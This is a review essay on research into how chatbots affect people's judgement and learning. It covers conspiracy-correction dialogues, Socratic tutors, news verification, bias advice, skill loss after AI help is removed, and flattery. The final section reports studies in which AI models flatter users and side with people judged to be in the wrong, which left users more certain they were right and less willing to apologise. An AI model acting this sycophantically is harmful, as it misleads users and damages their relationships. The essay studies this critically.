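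Improvement is easier to judge when the original belief was false. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants told GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, what they believed and what evidence had convinced them, and it replied with facts that addressed that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

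This result is impressive because people who believe conspiracy theories are notoriously hard to persuade. Some of the same researchers have also reported that short conversations with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are particularly harmful (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

But correcting a belief is different from improving someone's judgement. Suppose Nadia thinks her brother's landlord can evict him on Friday, and a chatbot shows her that the law requires a month's notice. She will probably make a better decision this week, but the next time somebody gives her an alarming deadline, she may believe it just as quickly.

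In this case, people seem to have changed their minds because of the facts the AI supplied. Rani and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any evidence against their theory. Someone who encounters a new conspiracy theory alone won't have such facts available.

Participants discussed only one conspiracy theory, but their belief in unrelated ones also fell, which hints at a broader effect. They may have started to expect better evidence, or they may have come to see conspiracies as less likely in general, which would help them reject false theories but also make them slower to accept a true one. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by having people judge new claims, some true and some false, without the AI.

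### Questions that weaken true beliefs too

A chatbot that only asks questions can't supply facts, so its users have to find their own reasons for changing their minds. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested one called Chip in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They based it on street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something instead of arguing about it. Chip asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, what reservations they had about it and how they would react to evidence against it. Other participants had no chatbot and typed either their reasons for believing the theory or their reservations about it.

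All three groups became less convinced, and no group changed significantly more than another, so about five minutes with Chip did no better than a writing exercise. Meyer and colleagues did not include a group that did nothing, which makes it unclear how much any of the three activities helped. They had picked a theory that each person agreed with fairly strongly, so some ratings would probably have fallen anyway.

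A fourth group wrote about their doubts about an ordinary food belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their confidence in that belief fell about as much as confidence in conspiracy theories did. Asking people about their doubts apparently weakens a belief whether or not it is well founded.

This is a serious problem for tutors that teach by asking questions. If Nadia has good reason to think her brother's job offer is genuine, ten minutes of being asked "How do you know?" could leave her less sure of something true. Better judgement would make her more confident in some beliefs and less confident in others, depending on the evidence. A study that measures only whether confidence fell will count any fall as progress, even when the evidence supported the belief.

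The questions also had the least effect on the people who might have needed them most. Those with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies didn't change significantly in any group, and neither did those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect the latter were really saying how sure they were that they were right.

### A month of real and fake news

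Rani and colleagues gave people new claims to judge on their own. They adapted Costello and colleagues' method to news pictures with headlines, using GPT-4o and a web search. In each of the three sessions, the chatbot discussed four items with participants, for up to nine rounds per item, and tried to persuade them of the right answer.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with the same items before it | +21.3 percentage points |
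| New items straight after the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The fall in the middle row is alarming, and Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large (p < 0.001), but there are several other explanations, most of which don't involve lasting harm.

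The simplest explanation is that people got bored. They may have judged headlines less carefully in their third 40-minute session, but there was no group without the chatbot for comparison.

Each person also judged very few items. The result rests on four new items per session, two real and two fake, judged after the chatbot conversation, so the 15.3-point fall amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person. All the items came from a pool of only 49. Accuracy fell almost entirely on the fake items. People may have stopped looking hard for signs of fakery because they were used to the chatbot doing it, or the fakes in the last session may have happened to be more convincing.

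The analysis covers only 67 of the 105 people who joined. Rani and colleagues compared these 67 people with themselves, so the fall can't be due to others dropping out. But people who complete three paid sessions may differ from those who quit, for example by being more willing to let a chatbot do the work, so the result might not hold for everyone.

The bottom row of the table gives the strongest reason to doubt that the chatbot did lasting damage. If it had, people should have done worse at the start of the next session, two weeks after they last used it. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Those figures are consistent with either no change or a substantial loss. Rani and colleagues suggest short-lived tiredness or dependence, which would explain the steeper fall straight after people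 used the chatbot.

The same figures are stronger evidence against the idea that participants learned something. By week 4, they had spent two long sessions hearing how to check sources and look for flaws in images, and they were no better at spotting fakes than when they began. Without a comparison group, we can't be sure the conversations had no benefit, because they might have prevented a larger decline. Still, these figures provide no evidence that persuasive AI teaches people to judge news.

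Many participants thought otherwise. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but coming to feel that the AI was teaching them, and another 14 as growing dependent on it. These counts are rough, because the paper cites one participant's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing dependence on the AI and growing scepticism towards it.

This chatbot argued for an answer. A tutor that asked questions might have done better, and Rani and colleagues looked for signs of this in the conversations. On fake items, the chatbot's guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation and higher accuracy afterwards, when people were alone, as supporters of desirable difficulties would predict. But the later correlation was modest (0.29) and only just significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of dozens the researchers calculated.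 When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they did worse afterwards, which supporters of reflection would not have predicted. Both findings are better treated as ideas to test in a trial than as results.

### Advice about everyday biases

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a larger experiment, with a direct comparison between a chatbot that advises and one that asks. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, is a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy. It randomly assigned British and American adults to face a series of decisions with one of the following:

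- no AI
- a chatbot they could consult if they wished
- a chatbot they had to message before answering, which gave advice
- a chatbot they had to message before answering, which asked questions to make them reflect

The decisions were designed to bring out well-known biases. In one, people imagined they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the local library was offering a better room for free. Those who had paid $300 for the hotel were more likely to stay with it than those who had paid a $30 deposit, although neither group could get its money back. In another, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport, gets stuck behind a truck and has to choose a route for next time. Many people switched to the route that makes drivers late more often.

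The table gives BIT's estimates of the size of each bias, in percentage points, for the 3,793 people in its final analysis. Smaller numbers are better.

| Bias | No AI | Chatbot that advised | Chatbot that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the hotel because of money already spent | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Dropping the better route after bad luck | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Giving up the cheap option once a decoy appears | 10 | 30 | 17 |

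Advice greatly reduced the first two biases and also reduced anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The hotel question somewhat exaggerates the bias it measures, because people who had paid only a deposit still owed $270, which gave them another reason to leave. The advice was still sound in both cases.

The chatbot's advice made people's judgement worse on the decoy question, which asked them to choose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online one for $125. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, meant to make the package at the same price look like a bargain. The chatbot could identify the trick and explain it, and still recommend the package as the most logical choice. People who trusted it picked up a bias that they mostly hadn't had before.

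The chatbot that asked questions made little difference, and none of its figures in the table differs significantly from those for people with no AI. It did make people more consistent across two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five lives by causing one death, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. This may not be an improvement, since many philosophers think the two cases are morally different.

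BIT then gave everyone two new problems to solve without the AI, one about a cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews and one about a choice of gym memberships that included a decoy. The groups did not differ significantly in bias. People who had just received good advice about money already spent were no better at ignoring the price of the ticket. The game that Morewedge and colleagues tested had a lasting effect on biases, but its players got feedback and practised, while BIT's participants received advice on only one problem of each kind.

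BIT also did not find that a few minutes of advice made people worse afterwards. However, its results are uncertain in both directions because many people left before the end. Without AI, 94% finished attentively, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the advising chatbot and 65% of those who had to answer its questions. BIT attributes this to the extra time and effort. It calculated that in the worst case, the dropouts could have greatly weakened or even reversed several of the effects seen with the AI. An employer or school that plans to require a conversation with a reflective chatbot before every decision should expect many people to try to avoid it.

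### Teaching students to reason or giving them ChatGPT

In a trial at Bocconi University in Milan, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year students short training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*). Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The training was a game with 12 two-choice questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a clear chain of causes and effects, explain why each step should happen, and say what would prove them wrong. Students without the training answered the same questions but got no lessons or feedback. Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university could raise awareness and sales of its branded merchandise among former students. The students with ChatGPT could use it for this task.

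AI software scored the reasoning in each answer. Twenty master's students, who didn't know which group anyone was in, rated how well the advice would raise awareness and sales. The table shows effects in standard deviations, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Training alone | ChatGPT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why the plan would work | +0.55 | No clear effect |
| Saying when the plan would fail | +0.85 | No clear effect |
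| Clear chain of reasoning | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| Number of ideas | Some increase | More than +0.5 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | About +0.5 | Small increase |
| Difference from other students' ideas | Increase | No clear effect |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Slight fall | +0.86 points |

The training changed how students argued and made their ideas more varied, but it did not raise their ratings. ChatGPT raised the average rating from about 2.1 to about 3.0. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT were rated no higher than the separate effects of each would predict.

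The scoring rubric explains much of this. To get a 5 for awareness, students had to propose many ways of reaching former students, such as LinkedIn groups, reunions and a scheme for recruiting ambassadors. To get a 5 for sales, they had to give reasons to buy and several ways of making buying easier, such as mobile checkout and international shipping. A chatbot can produce a list like that in seconds. The rubric gave no marks for explaining why a tactic would work or when it wouldn't. Answers were limited to 180 words, so a student who wrote that premium products wouldn't suit recent graduates on low salaries had less room for another tactic. When Asirvatham and colleagues compared answers that were otherwise similar, those with more about when the plan would fail got lower ratings, and so did those with ideas less like everybody else's.

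Raters also agreed with one another more about answers from students who had ChatGPT but no training than about answers from students who had neither (0.53 versus 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asirvatham and colleagues think this may be because the ChatGPT answers were closer to what experts would say. ChatGPT did bring students' answers closer to the recommendations of all three experts the researchers had consulted: a marketing professor, the manager of the university shop and a former student with relevant expertise.

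The raters weren't necessarily wrong. A shop manager who asks for ways to sell more sweatshirts may well prefer ten sensible tactics to three tactics and a list of conditions. ChatGPT also kept 0.36 points of its 0.86-point advantage after the researchers adjusted for writing style, reasoning and the number and variety of ideas, so those qualities didn't fully explain it. Unusual ideas can also be bad. The trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), lists ratings of novelty, feasibility and quality among the planned outcomes. Those would better measure whether the trained students' ideas were good than the ratings in the main analysis do.

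The choice of rubric could decide the result of any trial of a wisdom tutor. Baltes's criteria include tolerating uncertainty, so an answer should gain marks for admitting when its advice would fail, but the merchandise rubric in effect took marks away for that admission. If raters scored advice to Nadia by counting the considerations in it, someone who pasted her problem into a chatbot would outscore someone who wrote two thoughtful sentences about what she and her brother owe each other.

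The trial's effective sample size is also smaller than its 1,053 students, because the researchers assigned 13 whole classes rather than individual students. Most combinations of training and ChatGPT had only three classes each. If just 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, 1,053 students in classes of about 81 would provide as much information as roughly 210 unrelated students. An effect as large as ChatGPT's could still be distinguished from chance in a sample that size. The smaller differences, including most of the supposed benefits of combining training with ChatGPT, are much less certain.

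Trained students with access to ChatGPT gave more explanations and more conditions in their answers than untrained students with access to it. Asirvatham and colleagues find it encouraging that the trained students kept using their new skills when ChatGPT could have done the work. But these students had finished the game only minutes earlier, and just before writing they saw an instruction to remember the skills from it. Some may have passed the instruction on to ChatGPT and let it supply the conditions. Nobody tested the students later on another problem without ChatGPT, and Asirvatham and colleagues accept that they can't say whether those who used ChatGPT learned anything or only handed in better work.

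## Experiments that take the AI away

Several researchers have let people use an ordinary chatbot, which answers whatever they ask, and then tested them without it. The Turkish students who practised maths with GPT Base did worse in the exam that followed, but other experiments have had different results. Most of the experiments involve tasks that have little to do with wisdom, such as fractions and chess, but they show what can happen to an ability when people let an AI do the practice for them.

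### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked through a set of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems without help. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

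The AI could see each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants could also skip any problem, and Liu, Christian and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
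| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments, with effect sizes of −0.45, −0.20 and −0.42. They also skipped more problems, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably overstates the gap. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People who couldn't do fractions failed this check if they worked alone, but with AI they could copy the answers and stay in. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) and only 6 of the 191 with it (3%).

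This flaw could explain nearly the whole gap. If the two groups were alike at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the check without AI. Suppose AI did no harm, so that the other 141 solved 74% of the final problems, while these 44 solved only 3%. The group's average would be 57%, the figure in the table.

The second experiment fixed the flaw in the first. Everyone began with three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The people without AI also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI, so a sudden change on the screen couldn't explain the result.

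The remaining gap was 6 percentage points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. It was similar (78% against 85%) among people who got all three easy fractions right. This is good evidence of a small harm, but one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, which probably helped people who had worked it out for themselves.

### Answers, hints and no AI at all

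At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Main use of the AI | Number of people | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% |
| Never had AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% |

Participants were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, but they chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions, or wanted to finish quickly, and might have done worse anyway. The groups scored similarly on the three easy fractions, but those scores are a poor measure of how hard someone will try on a harder problem.

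The 37 people who ignored the AI practised on their own, like the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems, probably because they were better at fractions or keener to begin with. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons may not be causal. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to assign some people to receive only hints and others only answers.

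*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same limitation. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help, but participants still decided whether to ask. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

### Giving up sooner

A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each of Liu and Christian's experiments. The researchers suggest that people may skip more because normal effort feels unusually slow after a run of instant answers, and because they haven't found out what they can do alone.

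A more ordinary explanation may be that participants lacked motivation. They received about $3 however they answered, and the instructions told them so. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, asks why anyone should have felt motivated after being encouraged to use AI and then suddenly losing it. She says she wouldn't have been, even though she enjoys fractions.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group earned the same. But people with nothing at stake may react more strongly to a small annoyance than people who care about the result. Paying for correct answers would help show whether participants couldn't solve the problems or didn't want to. The researchers also tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

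### Twelve weeks of chess

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) followed 216 members of chess clubs who played training games against a computer for 12 weeks. The program alerted every player when a position contained an especially good move, but didn't reveal the move. After each of these turns, it confirmed that the player had found the move or explained what it was. A randomly chosen half also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the software.

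Players with the button improved by 30%, and players without it by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, one researcher's account of the experiment, says that requests for tips rose from about 5 a game in the first week to 11 in the last. Some players knew this was bad for them, including one who said, according to Knowledge at Wharton, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what they would want in future training, 40% of players with the button chose no tips at all.

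The gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended, when any irritation at losing the button should have passed. This is stronger evidence of a lasting difference than an immediate test would provide.

Some of the gap probably came from practising less, since players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, that would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%, leaving 19 percentage points of the gap unexplained. Help did the most harm on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost less by having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than weaker ones.

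The reliable finding is that people learned less when they could get the answer whenever they wanted it. Both groups still improved at chess, so the results don't show that AI made anyone worse. Glessmer notes that both groups also learned more than players who hadn't taken part, but that comparison is weak because players weren't assigned at random to stay out of the experiment.

The alerts pointed out where to think without saying what to think, as a good questioning tutor might. But the software, like GPT Tutor, already had the right answers.

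### Studying with ChatGPT

Two experiments on studying with ChatGPT had opposite results, perhaps because of how much time the students spent.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others were told not to. About 45 days later, the students took a surprise 20-question test. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, compared with 68.5% for the others, an effect size of 0.68.

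Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, split almost equally between the two groups. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so many questions may have been about topics the student hadn't researched. Nobody monitored whether the second group avoided AI, and if some of them used it, the true gap could be larger.

The students with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, and the others 5.8 hours. When Barcaui adjusted for the difference in time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5, which was still significant. The ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place, although the paper presents the result as a sign of faster forgetting. Nobody tested the students straight after their talks, and the paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%.

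In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) kept study time nearly equal. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A random half could use AI, and about two thirds of them did. Everyone took a test straight afterwards and returned about a week later to take another test and write a new essay, all without AI.

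Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations each time. Graders who didn't know who had used AI also rated those students' second essays as clearer and more relevant to the question, but not significantly better overall.

Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the first gain. Cheating wouldn't so easily explain why the students also wrote better a week later.

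Both groups in this experiment spent about 33 minutes learning, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Barcaui's students could finish early, and those with ChatGPT apparently did. Contractor and Reyes warn that AI may help students learn more per minute but lead them to spend fewer minutes learning. They cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework marks but lowered exam marks, mainly among students who finished their homework suspiciously fast.

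How students used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who had it do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better while they had it, but their essays a week later were no better. Those who used it mainly for explanations were still 0.29 standard deviations ahead on the second test, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. As with the fractions, students chose how to use the AI, and these groups had only about 23 and 35 people.

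Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations. Many of those experiments used AI designed to coach people, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary chatbots. Still, it counts against any general claim that people learn less when AI helps them. Two of the experiments tested people later, one on writing cover letters after a day and the other on modifying computer code after a week. Both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations.

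### Learning to program

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to write two short programs using Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs. A few minutes later, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, an effect size of 0.74.

The developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which wasn't a significant difference. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had made more errors while working and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

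The developers who used AI knew less about the new library afterwards than those who didn't, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could, which encourages copying. This finding is narrower than what people took from the paper. Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that they were treating it as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. Seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it do all the coding averaged 39%. These groups are too small to prove anything, and the developers chose their own approach.

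*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. The study included at most 35 developers, who worked faster with AI but were afterwards slower at tasks such as finding bugs.

### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) set off much of the public debate with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a small early study. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays using AI, a search engine or no tools, while sensors on their scalps recorded electrical activity in their brains. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, so that those who had used AI wrote without it and those who had written unaided used AI. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that AI users showed weaker connections between brain regions and were worse at quoting their own essays, and that people who gave up AI in the fourth session didn't fully return to normal.

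Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) give several reasons to doubt this. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the last session. Participants in that session returned to essay topics they had already seen, and no group kept its original tool, so practice could have affected the results.

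The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. Weaker connections may reflect lower motivation or a change in attention or strategy rather than poor thinking. The difficulty with quoting has a simple explanation, since people can't easily remember sentences they didn't write. The study justifies running better experiments, but it shouldn't count as evidence of lasting damage.

### Not learning, losing a skill and trying less hard

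Suppose Nadia takes every family quarrel to a chatbot for a year, then has to handle one with her brother alone and does it badly. She may never have learned to see his side. She may once have been good at seeing it but got out of practice. Or she may still be able to see it, but find the effort tiresome when she expects a quick answer. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and researchers need different evidence to establish each one.

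| Explanation | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|
| She never learned | She does no better than at the start, while similar people who practised alone improve |
| She lost a skill | She does worse than at the start on equally hard problems, and similar people don't |
| She tried less hard | She does as well as similar people once she has a good reason to try |

Most of these experiments measure learning rather than the loss of existing skills. Shen and Tamkin's developers didn't know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The chess players kept improving, but more slowly. Liu and Christian's results probably reflect both missed practice and reduced effort. People who had asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final fraction problems than on the first three, but the first three were easier, and ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to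 add fractions.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly argues that such experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a study of doctors who clearly had the skill already. When they performed colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

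That is a worrying drop of about a fifth in something that matters far more than a quiz. But the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI, so the drop may have come from differences between the patients in the two periods or from heavier workloads for the doctors.

Other researchers found no lasting harm or benefit from using AI. The same paper cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI improved performance while people had it, but who detected neither learning nor loss of skill afterward. Shen and Tamkin describe comparable results from Wu and colleagues, whose participants wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI but lost that advantage when they later worked alone.

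### How far this is from wisdom

The main experiments differ in how long people used AI and how long they waited for a test.

| Task | Time with AI | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions and reading | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Worse than practising alone |
| Programming | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes later | Worse than practising alone |
| Learning a topic and writing an essay | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later | Better than studying without AI |
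| Preparing a talk | Up to two weeks | About 45 days later | Worse than studying without AI |
| Chess | 12 weeks | After training and again weeks later | Less improvement than with alerts alone |

Nearly all the comparison groups did the same work without AI. That is the right comparison for students who have to do the exercises anyway, but in private life the alternative to a chatbot may be no practice at all. Without a chatbot, Nadia might decide whether to lend the money with less than ten minutes' thought.

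None of these experiments measured wise reasoning, and only the chess experiment combined months of use with a delayed test. The study of real and fake news came closer to everyday judgement, but it had no group without the chatbot. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that we can't tell from existing measurements whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to independent tests of what they can do, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

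Unlike a chatbot's answer to a fraction problem, its opinion about a family quarrel may still require some thought before a person acts on it, so the person might still make more of the useful effort.

Of these experiments, the reading one comes closest to testing wise reasoning. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether removing library fines helps readers, and chose how one author would reply to the other. This takes some ability to see an argument from another person's side. People who had just used AI did worse, though they only had to choose from four answers about strangers' opinions.

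Some evidence from jobs that involve dealing with people is also encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which AI help enabled customer-support agents to learn. Answering a customer's complaint is more like Nadia's phone call than adding fractions is, though the agents' employer decides what counts as a good outcome.

Persistence probably matters for wisdom too, because the first answer to a hard personal question is often the most convenient one. Nadia has better reasons to keep thinking than someone earning $3 for solving a set of fraction problems, because her decision involves her own money and her brother. But the chess players also cared about what they were doing, and they pressed the button more often over the weeks.

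## Experiments on AI advice, flattery and self-assessment

A chatbot asked about a family quarrel usually gets only one side of the story. Several researchers have tested how people's judgement changes when they ask an AI personal and moral questions, especially when the AI takes their side.

### How flattery makes people too sure

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to agree either way. Sycophancy arises partly because models are trained on people's reactions to their answers.

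Flattery works against intellectual humility because people mistake it for a second opinion. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 60% chance that she is right to refuse her brother the loan, and she asks a friend. This friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. If the friend agrees, her confidence should rise to 80%:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

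If a chatbot agrees with her 95% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, so her confidence should stay at 60%. But if she trusts it as much as she trusts her friend, her confidence will rise to 80%, and she will have less reason to ask what her brother thinks.

### Flattering replies about real conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged that all of these people behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one post by somebody who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed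 to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

This test used only posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, so it could show that models were too kind but not that they were too harsh. In replies to ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models' rate seems to have been 48 percentage points higher.

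Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply that either approved of or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

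| Experiment | People | Being in the right, flattered minus criticised | Willingness to repair, flattered minus criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair". Replies had a similar influence whether people thought a human or an AI wrote them, even though people trusted the AI less. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. The letters are better evidence than the ratings because they required people to do something,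 though nobody sent them.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be how they discouraged apologies. In Nadia's case, a chatbot that only praised her for setting boundaries would leave out her brother's fear of losing his flat.

An important weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

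### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering version of GPT-4o, a neutral version, a challenging version or no AI. Those with AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers had to run its replies through the model a second time to remove leftover praise.

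The flattered group scored almost the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility, one of the main outcomes (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). The flattered group also didn't rate themselves significantly higher than the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did.

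These results suggest that part of the large effect in Cheng's experiments came from the criticism. They also count against the hope that an AI can teach humility just by offering several points of view, because three weeks of this produced no more humility than three weeks of flattery. But humility questionnaires are crude, and people may have become worse at handling particular quarrels without changing their general opinion of themselves.

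Flattery did make people less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. The flattered group scored 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for the neutral group, although it spent no less time with other people. By the end, its members were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. This could harm their judgement indirectly, since friends and family are the people most likely to tell them when they are being unfair.

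The results on political opinions are less reassuring. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. According to PsyPost, they concluded that people's "preference for and blindness to" flattery could create echo chambers.

### Warning labels and other remedies

The simplest remedy for AI flattery is to warn people about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships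 and well-being.

The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no label significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People can apparently know that a chatbot flatters its users and still believe what it says about them.

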